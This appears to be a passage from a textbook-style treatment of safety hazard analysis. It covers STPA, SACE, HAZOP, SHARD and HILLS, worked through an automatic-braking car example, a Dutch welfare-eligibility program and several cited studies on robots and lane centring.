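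### Bringing outsiders into the analysis

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, brought people from outside the responsible organisation into an analysis of Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and has no learned component, but the question of whose losses count is the same as for a system that has one. The city describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms, and the researchers wanted to know what other people could add to that description.

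Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the municipality, two for a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, and two for civil society organisations. The researchers call the municipal staff direct stakeholders and the other four indirect stakeholders. The mapping workshops, one for each group, lasted three hours. Two of the direct stakeholders and all four indirect stakeholders attended. The researchers handed out a draft map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it, with 11 guiding questions. The participants corrected the map, first alone and then together, and the researchers merged the six results.

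The participants' additions reflected their jobs:

- **Civil society staff** added ways for a citizen to complain, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version of the software.
- **Municipal staff** added the political bodies that commission and approve such programs.
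- **Ombudsman staff** added counsellors and support organisations for young people. They also raised the possibility that a check might fail because a citizen's data were out of date.

The researchers then used the merged map in an analysis with STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback in a model of who controls what. They listed three losses: wrongful denial of benefits, deterioration of the program's performance, and a citizen's inability to contest a decision. They included the remark about old data in a scenario in which a caseworker trusts Avola too much, accepts its mistaken advice and denies benefits to someone entitled to them. A purely technical team might overlook the inability to contest a decision, because this loss can occur after the program has finished its work. The deterioration in performance looks more like a cause of losses than a loss itself.

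No welfare applicants took part, so others represented the people with the most to lose. The developers of Avola were also absent. The ombudsman staff contributed least to the map and doubted that it suited their work, which focuses on how a citizen is affected. One of them noted that the only human connection on the map was the contact between citizen and caseworker. The participants helped only with the map, and the researchers did the rest of the STPA, so the participants influenced the list of losses indirectly at most.

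De Troya and colleagues conclude that the participants revealed hazards that the register alone would not have shown. But the register is a weak baseline, and the researchers had also read the city's internal assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights. They learned from that assessment, rather than from a participant, that the city did not track Avola's error rates.

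## System functions and the context they operate in

A list of losses shows an analyst what to prevent but not which behaviour could cause it. When the example car brakes hard, it may save a pedestrian on one street and injure the people in the vehicle behind on another. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to know the car's function (what its makers intend it to do) and its operating context.

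### Stating a function

The same machine can have different hazards in different contexts. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a humanoid robot that helps people in a retirement home and a physically identical one that works in a factory. A grip suitable for handling a gearbox could break a resident's wrist.

The function matters most for omissions. A car from 1990 does not brake by itself when its driver overlooks a pedestrian, but this is not considered unsafe behaviour by the car, because automatic braking was not one of its functions. Whether an action is too late or unwarranted also depends on the function. Some dangers, such as a battery fire with people nearby, exist whatever the car's function.

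The function of the example car's automatic braking could read:

- F1: When a person is in the car's path or about to enter it, and the driver does not react, the car slows in time to avoid hitting them. At other times it leaves the braking to the driver.

F1 mentions neither the detector nor the camera. If it read "the detector marks every pedestrian", a car that marked a pedestrian but then braked too gently would still fulfil it. The team would also have to rewrite it if they replaced the camera with radar, even though the system's function would be the same. "Person" includes wheelchair users, whom the original requirements left out. A statement like F1 can be written only for a system with a fixed function, which a general-purpose AI model does not have.

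Hawkins and colleagues follow the same rule for safety requirements, which they say should describe behaviour visible at the boundary of the whole system. For example, they require an autonomous car to keep far enough from the vehicle in front to prevent a rear-end collision. They derive requirements for the car's brakes only later, from the design.

F1 does not define "in time". According to *1.1 Identifying hazards*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a team cannot define safe behaviour until it has identified the hazards of the operation. The centre considers brainstorming and checklists adequate in many cases, particularly when a robot takes over well-understood work in a closed environment. A city street is an open environment, so the example team needs a more systematic method.

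### From capabilities to hazardous scenarios

SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems, has eight stages. In the first, the team defines the operating context, and in the second it identifies hazardous scenarios. The example car's driver remains in charge, but the guidance also covers systems that share responsibility with a person. Each stage ends with an activity that turns its results into a safety argument. The other activities are:

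| Activity | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define autonomous capabilities | The concept of the system and its uses | A description of what the system does by itself |
| 2. Define and validate the operational domain model | The capabilities, and assumptions about where, when and in what conditions the system will work | The model and a validation report |
| 3. Define and validate operating scenarios | The capabilities and the operational domain model | Scenario descriptions and a validation report |
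| 5. Define interactions with the environment | The operational domain model and the scenarios | The steps of each scenario, with the interactions and decisions they involve |
| 6. Analyse decisions | The decision points and the possible states of the environment | A decision analysis report |
| 7. Identify hazardous scenarios | The decision analysis report | A list of hazardous scenarios |
| 8. Validate the hazardous scenarios | The list and the reasoning behind it | A validation report |

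For the example car, the capabilities description would state that the car can brake by itself but cannot steer, and that the driver has to watch the road at all times.

The operational domain model describes the conditions under which developers can show that the system is acceptably safe. Car makers usually call it the operational design domain. The example team might include city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, daylight or dusk, and dry or wet roads without ice. This model, the capabilities and the scenarios together define the operating context.

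The main difficulty is choosing the level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a model for an office robot can include "walls" and still omit an important distinction, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall. Similarly, a model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately. But the number of combinations grows quickly with added detail. Six features with four possible values each give 4,096 combinations, and six values each give 46,656. The team may therefore have to revise the level of detail once it knows which differences affect safety.

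A scenario is a sequence of scenes, or snapshots of the environment, linked by actions and events. For example, a scenario might start with a scene in which a person stands at the kerb as the car approaches, and continue with the person stepping out and the car braking. Nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, but the team can find some of the missing ones by having people with different experience review the list, or by comparing it with data from systems already on the road.

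In activity 5, the team breaks each scenario into steps. At some steps the system has to determine something, which the team writes as a yes-or-no question such as "Is anyone at the kerb?" At others it has to select an action. The team then looks for interactions at each step, including "non-mission interactions" with people or things that the task does not ordinarily involve. One such interaction, with the vehicle behind the example car, is easy to overlook because F1 concerns only the person ahead and the driver.

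### Whether to brake for someone at the kerb

In Activity 6, the team examines one decision at a time. It lists the real state of the world, the system's "belief state" (its internal picture of the world), and the options, then works out what would happen in each combination.

Suppose the example car is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 metres from a place where someone might be standing at the kerb. The controller can keep the car's speed, slow to 30 km/h or brake hard to a stop. If a person steps out, she does so when the car is 8 metres away.

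The distance a car needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. With hard braking at 8 m/s², and ignoring any delay before the brakes act, the car needs about 12.1 metres from 50 km/h and 4.3 metres from 30 km/h. A car still travelling at 50 km/h therefore hits the person at about 29 km/h, even if it brakes fully as soon as she steps out, while a car that has already slowed to 30 km/h stops more than three metres short of her. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over the preceding 32 metres takes a gentle deceleration of about 1.9 m/s².

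| Real state at the kerb | What the car believes | Keeps its speed | Eases off | Brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who steps out | A person is there | H1 | Safe | Avoids H1, but a vehicle behind may hit the car |
| A person who steps out | Nobody is there | H1 | Safe | Avoids H1, but a vehicle behind may hit the car |
| A person who stays put | A person is there | Safe | Safe | H2 if a vehicle follows closely |
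| A person who stays put | Nobody is there | Safe | Safe | H2 if a vehicle follows closely |
| Nobody, only a postbox | A person is there | Safe | Safe | H2 if a vehicle follows closely |
| Nobody, only a postbox | Nobody is there | Safe | Safe | H2 if a vehicle follows closely |

For any given real state, both beliefs lead to the same outcomes. If the car keeps its speed and the person steps out, it hits her whether or not the detector marked her. This is why Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of the definition of a hazardous scenario and treat it as a possible cause. Their definition combines an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment and the system's decision. For the example car, the table produces two hazardous scenarios:

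- HS1: The car is driving along a city street, a person at the kerb steps into its path, and the car keeps its speed.
- HS2: The car is driving along a city street with another vehicle close behind, nobody enters the road, and the car brakes hard.

The beliefs are still useful for finding causes. If the car keeps its speed because it believes nobody is there, the detector has made an error. If it correctly believes someone is there and keeps its speed anyway, the controller's rules are at fault. Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example of the second kind, in which an insulin pump correctly registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but does not change the dose. McDermid and colleagues recommend one analysis for errors in the system's picture of the world and another for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect.

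Even a perfect detector would not be enough to decide what the car should do at the kerb, because it would detect a person in both of the first two real states but not whether she was about to step out. Keeping speed is dangerous if she steps out, and braking hard may be dangerous if she stays where she is. Easing off is safe in every row, but only with these figures. If she stepped out three metres in front of the car, it would hit her even at 30 km/h.

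The car also has no information about the vehicle behind because its only camera faces forward, so it cannot determine when hard braking would cause H2. The team could add a rear sensor, or have the controller slow the car gently whenever it detects someone at the kerb, which would make needless hard braking less likely.

The first two rows also show a gap in the list of hazards. Braking hard for a person who steps out is not H2, because the car has good reason to brake, but the following vehicle may still hit the car. The analysis by Hawkins and colleagues includes a similar case, where a robot correctly stops for an object and may then become an obstruction itself. The example team could delete "without cause" from H2 or record the rear-end collision as a separate hazard.

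In the same activity, the team can rate how severe each outcome would be. A robot that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones, so a team whose operational domain model has a single entry for "people" might underestimate the danger.

### Whole system or learned component first

The kerb analysis works down from the car to the detector, but a team could instead start with the detector's errors. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends considering the whole "AI-modulated system" before focusing hazard analysis on the AI component. The term covers the people and equipment around the component and the training and design work that shaped it.

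Many hazard analysis techniques require engineers to know how each component responds to its inputs and how it can fail. For a simple learned component, engineers may be able to list the kinds of error, such as false alarms, misses, or values that are too high or too low, but they cannot predict which inputs will cause them.

Adelard also considers it very unlikely that engineers can build enough confidence in the component itself. The case for using it must then rest on the wider system, and can take three forms:

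- The system tolerates the component's errors.
- Another part of the system, or a person, stops the errors from causing harm.
- The component reduces other risks by more than it adds.

None of these claims can be checked by looking at the detector alone. For example, whether the driver would notice a pedestrian the detector missed depends on how closely the driver is watching the road.

Adelard proposes that a team first define the system's boundary and then model the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture, its operators' tasks and its supply chain. The team searches for hazards only after building these models, using prompts to challenge the assumptions in each one. For the model of the operators' tasks, the team might ask what happens if people trust the component too much.

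If the example team started with the detector, it would probably list missing boxes, false boxes and boxes in the wrong place. It could trace missing boxes to H1 and, if someone thought of the vehicle behind, false boxes to H2. But it would overlook the case where the detector marks the person at the kerb and the controller maintains the car's speed, because the detector has made no error.

Starting with the whole system has the opposite weakness, because some dangers appear only once engineers know the design. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that uses cameras to measure its distance from the footpath. The chosen cameras work poorly in intense sunlight at a sharp angle to the road, so the shuttle may drive too close to pedestrians. A team that had not yet chosen the cameras would have had little reason to consider the angle of the sun.

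SACE therefore includes a sixth stage that works from the components upwards. Engineers examine the known limits and failure modes of the components in the design, and may have to change the design or restrict how the system operates. McDermid and colleagues call this stage "bottom up" and the first five largely "top down". For the example car, engineers might learn that low sun blinds the camera, add sun angle to the operational domain model and repeat the kerb analysis.

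Both searches are necessary, but it seems better to start with the whole system. A detector makes many errors, and a team needs something like HS1 to judge which of them matter. A team that already knows which detector it will use can include the detector's weaknesses in the first operational domain model. Adelard acknowledges that researchers still have to establish how far existing techniques such as HAZOP work for systems with AI components.

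### Outside the declared context

Suppose the example team learns that its detector often misses people in dark clothes at dusk, and responds by removing dusk from the operating context. The team no longer has to show in the safety case that the car is safe at dusk, but the restriction does not stop the car from being on the road then. McDermid and colleagues think it is unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay within their intended domain, and the seventh stage of SACE covers what happens when they leave it.

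A system can leave its context because the environment changes suddenly, as when a car meets a flash flood. It may also fail to detect the boundary of that context, or detect it too late. Sometimes the boundary is vague. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and has no clear way to tell when sleet has become snow. Even when a system detects the boundary, there may be nobody to take over.

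The team first uses a description of the environment outside the boundary to look for hazardous scenarios there. This search covers only conditions that someone can imagine. The team must then show that the system can recognise the boundary well enough, usually by approximation. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car may drive itself only when rain is below a certain intensity, which it judges using the rain sensor of its windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the limit, so the approximation errs on the safe side.

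The example car could similarly use its headlamp light sensor to switch off automatic braking before the light becomes too dim for the detector. On a street with patches of deep shade, this function might then switch on and off repeatedly. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating a system as outside its context for a minimum period in such cases. However, because automatic braking is a backstop, keeping it off in good light removes protection that would have worked for a pedestrian.

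A light sensor also cannot detect whether the people on the street resemble those in the training images. Researchers are developing "out-of-distribution" detectors to flag inputs unlike the training data. Adelard advises against relying heavily on them because they depend on the same training data as the component they monitor and so share many of its problems. It recommends using the hazard analysis of the whole system to explore the consequences of such errors. Operators of an industrial site may also be able to adapt the environment to the component, for instance by installing more lights, but a car maker cannot do this for every street.

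Crossing the boundary of the operating context can itself be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish four states, according to whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its context, and have the team examine each change between states. Their example is a ship meant to steer itself only in wide channels. It may keep control when the channel narrows, or hand control back in a wide channel when the crew are not ready.

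Handing control to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers needed about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. The driver of the example car is already steering, so that figure does not apply directly. But a driver who does not notice that the automatic braking has switched off may still rely on it.

Finally, the team chooses a "minimum risk strategy", which sets out how the system should behave outside its context. Some systems can return to their context, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again, but a car designed only for daylight cannot do this after dark. The people who bear the risk, such as passengers and other road users, are often not the engineers who judge it acceptable, so Hawkins and colleagues want the team to document and communicate the basis for that judgement.

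For the example car at dusk, one strategy is to switch off the automatic braking and warn the driver. Another is to leave it on and warn the driver that it may miss people. Leaving it on could save some pedestrians, but only if the driver does not rely on it and it does not cause too much needless braking. To choose, the team has to test the car at dusk, even though its safety case includes no claim about how well the detector works then.

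## Types of unsafe behaviour found with guide words

The kerb analysis compared three options: keeping the car's speed, easing off and braking hard. A team that considers only the options designed into the controller will overlook other ways the car might behave, such as braking too gently, half a second too late or in short bursts. To find these, the team can apply guide words such as "omitted" or "late" to each function and ask how the function could deviate from its intended behaviour.

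### How a HAZOP study works

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, came out of the chemical industry in the 1970s. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, gives two examples from that setting. "More" applied to temperature means that the process gets too hot, and "reverse" applied to flow means that the product runs backwards. The current international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), from the International Electrotechnical Commission. For the example car, a study could run as follows:

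1. A study leader sets the scope and brings together people from several disciplines, such as the engineers responsible for the detector, the controller and the brakes, and someone who studies drivers.
2. The team divides the design into parts and writes down what each part should do.
3. The team takes one property of a part, such as braking force, and combines it with a guide word. "Less" gives the deviation "the car brakes less hard than intended".
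4. The team looks for causes. The controller may have placed the pedestrian further away than she is, for example.
5. The team works out the consequences, here a collision with the pedestrian.
6. The team notes any existing safeguards and gives a named person an action, such as testing the distance estimate on wet roads.
7. A recorder enters all this in one row of a worksheet, and the team moves on to the next guide word.

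The usual guide words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after. "As well as" means the intended thing happens together with something extra, and "other than" means something different happens instead.

IEC says guide words are meant to stimulate the team's imagination, so the results depend heavily on who is on the team. Guiochet adds that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field, so someone with experience has to do it. IEC also regards a HAZOP as a supplement to codes of practice, not a replacement for them.

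### SHARD and the types of software behaviour

Software has no temperature or pressure, and in the early 1990s engineers doubted whether the chemical industry's guide words would work for it. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed a variant called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). He took his guide words from research on how computers fail, and applied them to each flow of information between two parts of a program:

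- **Omission:** the information does not arrive.
- **Commission:** information arrives when none should have.
- **Early** or **late:** the information arrives at the wrong time.
- **Wrong value:** the information is incorrect, either detectably ("coarse") or undetectably ("subtle").

In the example car, the controller can reject a coarse error, such as the detector reporting a box outside the edges of the image. A subtle error, such as a confident box around a postbox, is harder to detect because it looks like any other box.

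The type also depends on which part of the system the analyst examines. When the detector misses a man in the road, the car fails to brake, which is an omission. But the controller still receives a list of boxes, with one box missing. Between the detector and the controller, the miss is therefore a subtle wrong value, and the controller cannot distinguish it from a correct report of an empty road.

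For each deviation, analysts look for causes where the flow starts and for effects where it ends. Pumfrey allows them to drop a deviation if its causes are acceptably improbable or its effects harmless, but they must record why. For the remaining deviations, they propose changes to the design or requirements for its more detailed parts.

Pumfrey tried an early version on a naval gun control system that engineers were connecting to a new class of frigate. The original developers had recorded little of their reasoning about safety. He and two engineers produced about seventy entries before other work ended the trial. The engineers seemed to have no difficulty using the guide words to question how the old system worked.

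A larger trial, on an aircraft's test and maintenance software, was slower. In two days, including training, a team of five analysed only seven flows. Some members could not read the design notation, and the team could not answer many of the questions it raised. The team still confirmed a suspected hazard that an earlier, complete hazard analysis had not described.

### Guide words for braking

The table applies SHARD's types to the function "brake for a pedestrian in the path". The car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver does not react.

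| Guide word | Behaviour | Context | Hazard | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The car does not brake | A man in dark clothes is in the path at dusk | H1 | The man |
| Commission | The car brakes hard for a shadow | A vehicle follows closely | H2 | Occupants of both vehicles |
| Commission | The car brakes hard for a shadow | The road behind is empty | None | Nobody |
| Early | The car brakes hard before a pedestrian has reached the kerb | A vehicle follows closely | H2 | Occupants of both vehicles |
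| Late | The car starts braking half a second late | A pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead | None | Nobody |
| Late | The car starts braking half a second late | A pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead | H1 | The pedestrian |
| Wrong value (too low) | The car brakes at half the intended force | A pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead | H1 | The pedestrian |
| Wrong value (too high) | The car brakes fully when gentle braking would do | A pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and a vehicle follows closely | H2 | Occupants of both vehicles |

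The two "late" rows differ only in the distance to the pedestrian. Under hard braking the car needs about 12 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres during the half-second delay, for a total of about 19 metres. It therefore stops in time when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, but hits her at about 29 km/h when she is 15 metres away. If the worksheet had one row for "late" and no column for context, the team would have to call the delay either dangerous or safe, and both answers would sometimes be wrong.

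The last row is another reason to delete "without cause" from H2, because the car has cause to brake but not to brake so hard.

SHARD's types describe single transmissions, which makes them awkward to use for a camera-based system. If the detector misses a man in ten consecutive images, the analyst has to treat this as a sequence of ten events. A team could add "intermittent" to the list to cover a car that brakes in bursts as the detector finds and loses the man.

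### What 168 combinations produced

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) analyses a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The study, done for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applied seven guide words to 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking and calculating how much to steer. The guide words were loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, incorrect direction, intermittent, not requested and locked function.

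Seven guide words and 24 functions give 168 combinations, from which the analysts derived 153 malfunctions. Some combinations had several meanings and others had none. The analysts judged that 113 of the malfunctions could lead to at least one of five hazards for the whole vehicle:

- The system steers too little, and the car leaves its lane.
- The system steers too much, and the car leaves its lane.
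- The system switches off unexpectedly.
- Control passes badly between the driver and the system.
- The system interferes with other systems in the car.

A separate analysis with STPA, which looks for unsafe commands, produced the same five and a sixth, which the analysts merged with the fourth.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 113 malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on the analyst's judgement. The list also includes six malfunctions of the driver alert, a function they had placed outside the scope of the hazard analysis. Some judgements in the appendices that NHTSA published with the report are puzzling. The entry for a system that does not activate when the driver asks is "not hazardous", but the entry for a system stuck in deactivated mode is that the car may leave its lane. The judgements are reversed for deactivation, where a system that does not deactivate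 is hazardous but one stuck in activated mode is not. There may be good reasons for these differences, but the tables have no column for recording them. Pumfrey's rule that analysts justify every deviation they discard would have helped explain the differences.

The scope was also narrow, because Becker and colleagues considered only malfunctions of the electronics and excluded errors of perception, such as those caused by poor light. The study therefore included the function "detect the left lane marking" but left out the most obvious reason for it to fail. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) treats perception as clearly safety-critical once drivers may turn to other activities, because a car that fails to identify lane markings could stray from its lane. Becker, Brewer and Yount later addressed the intended functionality of a more automated motorway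 system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (2020).

### Effort and level of detail

At the pace of Pumfrey's aircraft team, 168 combinations would take about eight days, or 40 person-days for a team of five. This estimate is rough because that team was unusually slow and seven flows with six failure classes each make only 42 combinations. But lane centring is only one feature of a car, and the estimate leaves out the driving situations, of which Becker and colleagues drew up 48 for their risk assessment. Pairing these situations with all 113 malfunctions would have given 5,424 cases, whereas pairing them with the five hazards gives 240 for each level of automation.

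Merging the malfunctions saves work but loses information. A system that steers slightly too far and one that steers in the opposite direction both appear under "steers too much", although the second probably leaves the driver less time to react.

Most of the 168 combinations concern causes within components. For example, "calculates a lower steering force than necessary" describes what happens inside the controller, while other road users would notice a car drifting out of its lane. Hawkins similarly observes in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that the study concentrates more on component malfunctions than on the behaviour of the vehicle. If the analysts had applied the seven guide words only to "keep the car in its lane", they would have had seven questions and probably found the first three hazards. They might well have missed the bad handover between driver and system, which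 comes from functions such as "deactivate if the driver is not paying attention".

A sensible compromise is to begin with a few functions of the whole vehicle, including those that involve the driver, and to examine components only to look for causes. For components, Hawkins describes a scheme with separate guide words for perception, planning and action. For example, "non-existent" might describe a perceived pedestrian who is not there, and "physically not possible" might describe a planned manoeuvre the car cannot perform. Hawkins warns that there is little guidance on adapting guide words to automated driving.

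### People as part of the design

HAZOP-UML, Guiochet's method for robots that work close to people, is one way to include the user from the start. UML (Unified Modeling Language) is a set of diagrams that software engineers use to describe a system. The analyst draws what the person and the robot do together and writes down the conditions that should hold before, during and after each task. The analyst then applies guide words to these conditions and to the messages the person and robot exchange, including physical ones such as a push on a handle.

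One of the robots helps elderly patients stand up. A condition for this task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a case where the patient tries to stand while the robot is somewhere else, and may fall. The battery must also have enough charge. If the charge is too low and the robot starts anyway, the patient may lose her balance halfway up. If the charge is sufficient but the robot registers it as too low, the robot does not start and the patient is only confused.

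Guiochet reports results for three robots. In each project, one analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, and experts then checked the results. The totals below combine the analyses of conditions and messages.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile factory robot with an arm (PHRIENDS) | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Robot that helps patients stand and walk (MIRAS) | 993 | 297 | 16 |
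| Factory robot that carries boxes of parts (SAPHARI) | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

The project with the fewest interpreted deviations produced the most hazards. The robots and analysts differed, so this is not a fair comparison, but it suggests that the number of deviations is a poor measure of how thorough an analysis was. Guiochet concedes that the method does not find every hazard. It concentrates on those that arise from the robot's tasks and its interactions with people.

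### HILLS and the inside of a learned component

None of these guide words were written for a component that learns. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes HILLS, a method that divides the system into three levels and runs a HAZOP on each. Its example is an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock by itself, using a camera and a YOLO detector, the type of network that Borg and colleagues used to detect pedestrians.

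| Level | Parts of the underwater vehicle | Example of a deviation | Result | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No data from the camera | The vehicle follows an erratic path | Add acoustic guidance |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings, deployment, localisation | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Check the labels |
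| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection | Imprecise feature extraction | Wrong outputs | Use more layers |

At the lifecycle level, the team examines the work of the people who built the model. Qi and colleagues redefine some of the old guide words, so that "less" refers to an amount of data and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. They also add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). Problems at the two lower levels are "latent hazards", because they can cause an accident only through the rest of the system.

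At the level of the model's internals, the team analyses each layer separately if the network has up to five layers. For larger networks, it groups the layers into blocks by function. Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to deal with at the higher levels, so a team can stop before this level if it has already found and mitigated all the hazards.

The lifecycle level looks the most useful for the example car. Applying "less" to data collection could lead the team to notice how few images show people at dusk. Applying "part of" to labelling could reveal that the instructions define a pedestrian as someone on foot, which would explain why nobody labelled the wheelchair users. Developers can correct both problems before they train the detector.

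Analysing the inside of the model is less promising. The entry for imprecise feature extraction lists "wrong outputs" as the effect and too few layers as the cause. An engineer learns from this that the network might need more layers, but not which people the car would fail to detect.

Qi and colleagues suggest two ways to connect the levels. The simpler is to look for matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level might be connected with "no action" at the system level. Matching guide words are weak evidence of a connection, because too little training data for the example car could cause missed pedestrians, late braking or braking for shadows, and these need not share a guide word with "less data". The direction of causation is also unclear, because Qi and colleagues attribute system-level hazards to problems in the lifecycle, but their matching rule looks for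 the causes of lower-level problems at a higher level. They accept that the choice of guide words is subjective and that matching works only in the ideal case where analysts have used identical words.

Qi and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each dependency. Experts would have to supply the probabilities. The published fragment uses invented ones, and Qi and colleagues leave open how to use such networks in practice.

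The underwater case shows that a team can carry out the steps. It covers only perception, although the vehicle also uses a learned component to plan its motion. Qi and colleagues did not compare the findings with those of an ordinary HAZOP on the same vehicle.

### Whether a learned component has an intention to deviate from

HAZOP rests on the assumption, as Qi and colleagues put it, that problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. A serious objection is that a pedestrian detector has training images instead of a complete specification, so for many images nobody has stated what it should do. Without an intention, "more than intended" and "other than intended" have no meaning.

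The usual reply is to state the intention for the function rather than the component. The braking table does this by comparing the car's behaviour with F1. F1 mentions no sensor, so "late" would mean the same in a car with radar, although the rows about shadows and dark clothes are specific to a camera. Pumfrey's work on the frigate supports this approach, since the engineers used guide words productively on a gun control system whose operation was largely undocumented. They needed to know what the system was for, but they did not need a full specification. HILLS takes a similar approach at the lifecycle level, because people know what they intend when they collect or label images even if they cannot specify the resulting network.

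The reply is convincing for a person already in the road but less convincing for a person at the kerb, because the team cannot judge whether the braking is early or late without knowing what that person was going to do. A rule such as slowing down for anyone at the kerb would settle this, but it is a new design decision that needs its own analysis.

Guide words also do not identify the conditions in which a deviation will occur. "Omission" prompts the team to consider a car that does not brake, but it does not suggest conditions such as dusk or dark clothing. The team has to identify those from the operating context, tests and knowledge of the detector.

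The intention itself may also be unsafe, for example if F1 covered only people on foot. Even when the car rightly brakes hard for someone who steps out, the vehicle behind may run into it. "As well as" might lead a HAZOP team to think of that collision, but SHARD has no equivalent guide word. A simple remedy is to add a row to the table for each context in which the car behaves "as intended", and ask who could still be hurt.

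## Unsafe control actions and the STPA method

Guide words prompt a team to look for deviations, so they work poorly for accidents in which everything does what its designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was built with those accidents in mind. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of the soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would not deploy. The pilots assumed they would deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

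No component had failed. The reversers stayed locked because deploying them in flight is dangerous, and the switches did not indicate that the aircraft had landed. STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains such accidents as inadequate control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses the commands using a process model, its internal picture of the process, which in a person is called a mental model. In the process model of the Tupolev's software, the aircraft was still in the air, and in the pilots' mental model, the reversers would work.

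Missing feedback can lead operators to use a control incorrectly, even in a simulator. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas conclude that the best remedy is to add the missing movement rather than buy stronger pedals.

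### Step 1: losses and hazards

The example team has already listed losses L1 to L4 and hazards H1 and H2. It now inverts each hazard to get a constraint that the car must satisfy:

- SC1: When the car is on course to hit a pedestrian, it must slow in time.
- SC2: The car must not brake hard while another vehicle follows closely.

SC2 is based on H2 with "without cause" deleted. The two constraints now conflict whenever a pedestrian steps out and another vehicle is close behind. The team has to give one of them priority, presumably SC1, or design the car to slow earlier so that the conflict arises less often. Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a solution such as a rear sensor into a constraint, because the team might then overlook a better one.

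### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of what controls what, with commands going down the page and feedback going up. In the example car, the driver is at the top, the brake controller in the middle, and the vehicle with its brakes at the bottom. The camera and detector are on the feedback path to the controller.

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
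| Driver | Vehicle | Commands to steer, accelerate and brake |
| Driver | Brake controller | Command to switch the automatic braking on or off |
| Brake controller | Vehicle | Command to brake with a given force |
| Vehicle | Brake controller | Feedback on speed |
| Camera and detector | Brake controller | Feedback on people ahead, as boxes with confidence scores |
| Brake controller | Driver | Feedback from a lamp that is lit while the automatic braking is on |
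| Vehicle and road | Driver | Feedback from what she sees, hears and feels |

The detector counts as a sensor here because it does not decide how the car moves. If a single neural network turned camera images directly into brake commands, that network would be the controller.

The team can check the diagram by listing each controller's responsibilities and the information it needs to meet them. The driver has to brake whenever the automatic braking will not, so she needs to know when that is. But the lamp shows only that the function is on, not whether the detector has marked the man at the kerb. The diagram also has two controllers that can command the brakes, so the team needs a rule for conflicting commands.

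Drawing the diagram can be useful in itself. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) reports that a team preparing for a driving competition changed its preliminary architecture several times because the drawing exposed flaws. But an arrow shows only that a command or signal can pass, not that the receiver will carry out the command or that the signal will be correct.

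### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or gives it for the wrong duration. The team applies these four types to each command in the diagram. For the brake controller's command to brake at 50 km/h, the result could be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
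| Not provided | U1: The controller does not command braking when a person is in the path and the driver does not react | H1 |
| Provided | U2: The controller commands hard braking when nobody is in the path and a vehicle follows closely | H2 |
| Provided | U3: The controller commands hard braking when a person steps out and a vehicle follows closely | H2 |
| Provided | U4: The controller commands half the necessary force when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead | H1 |
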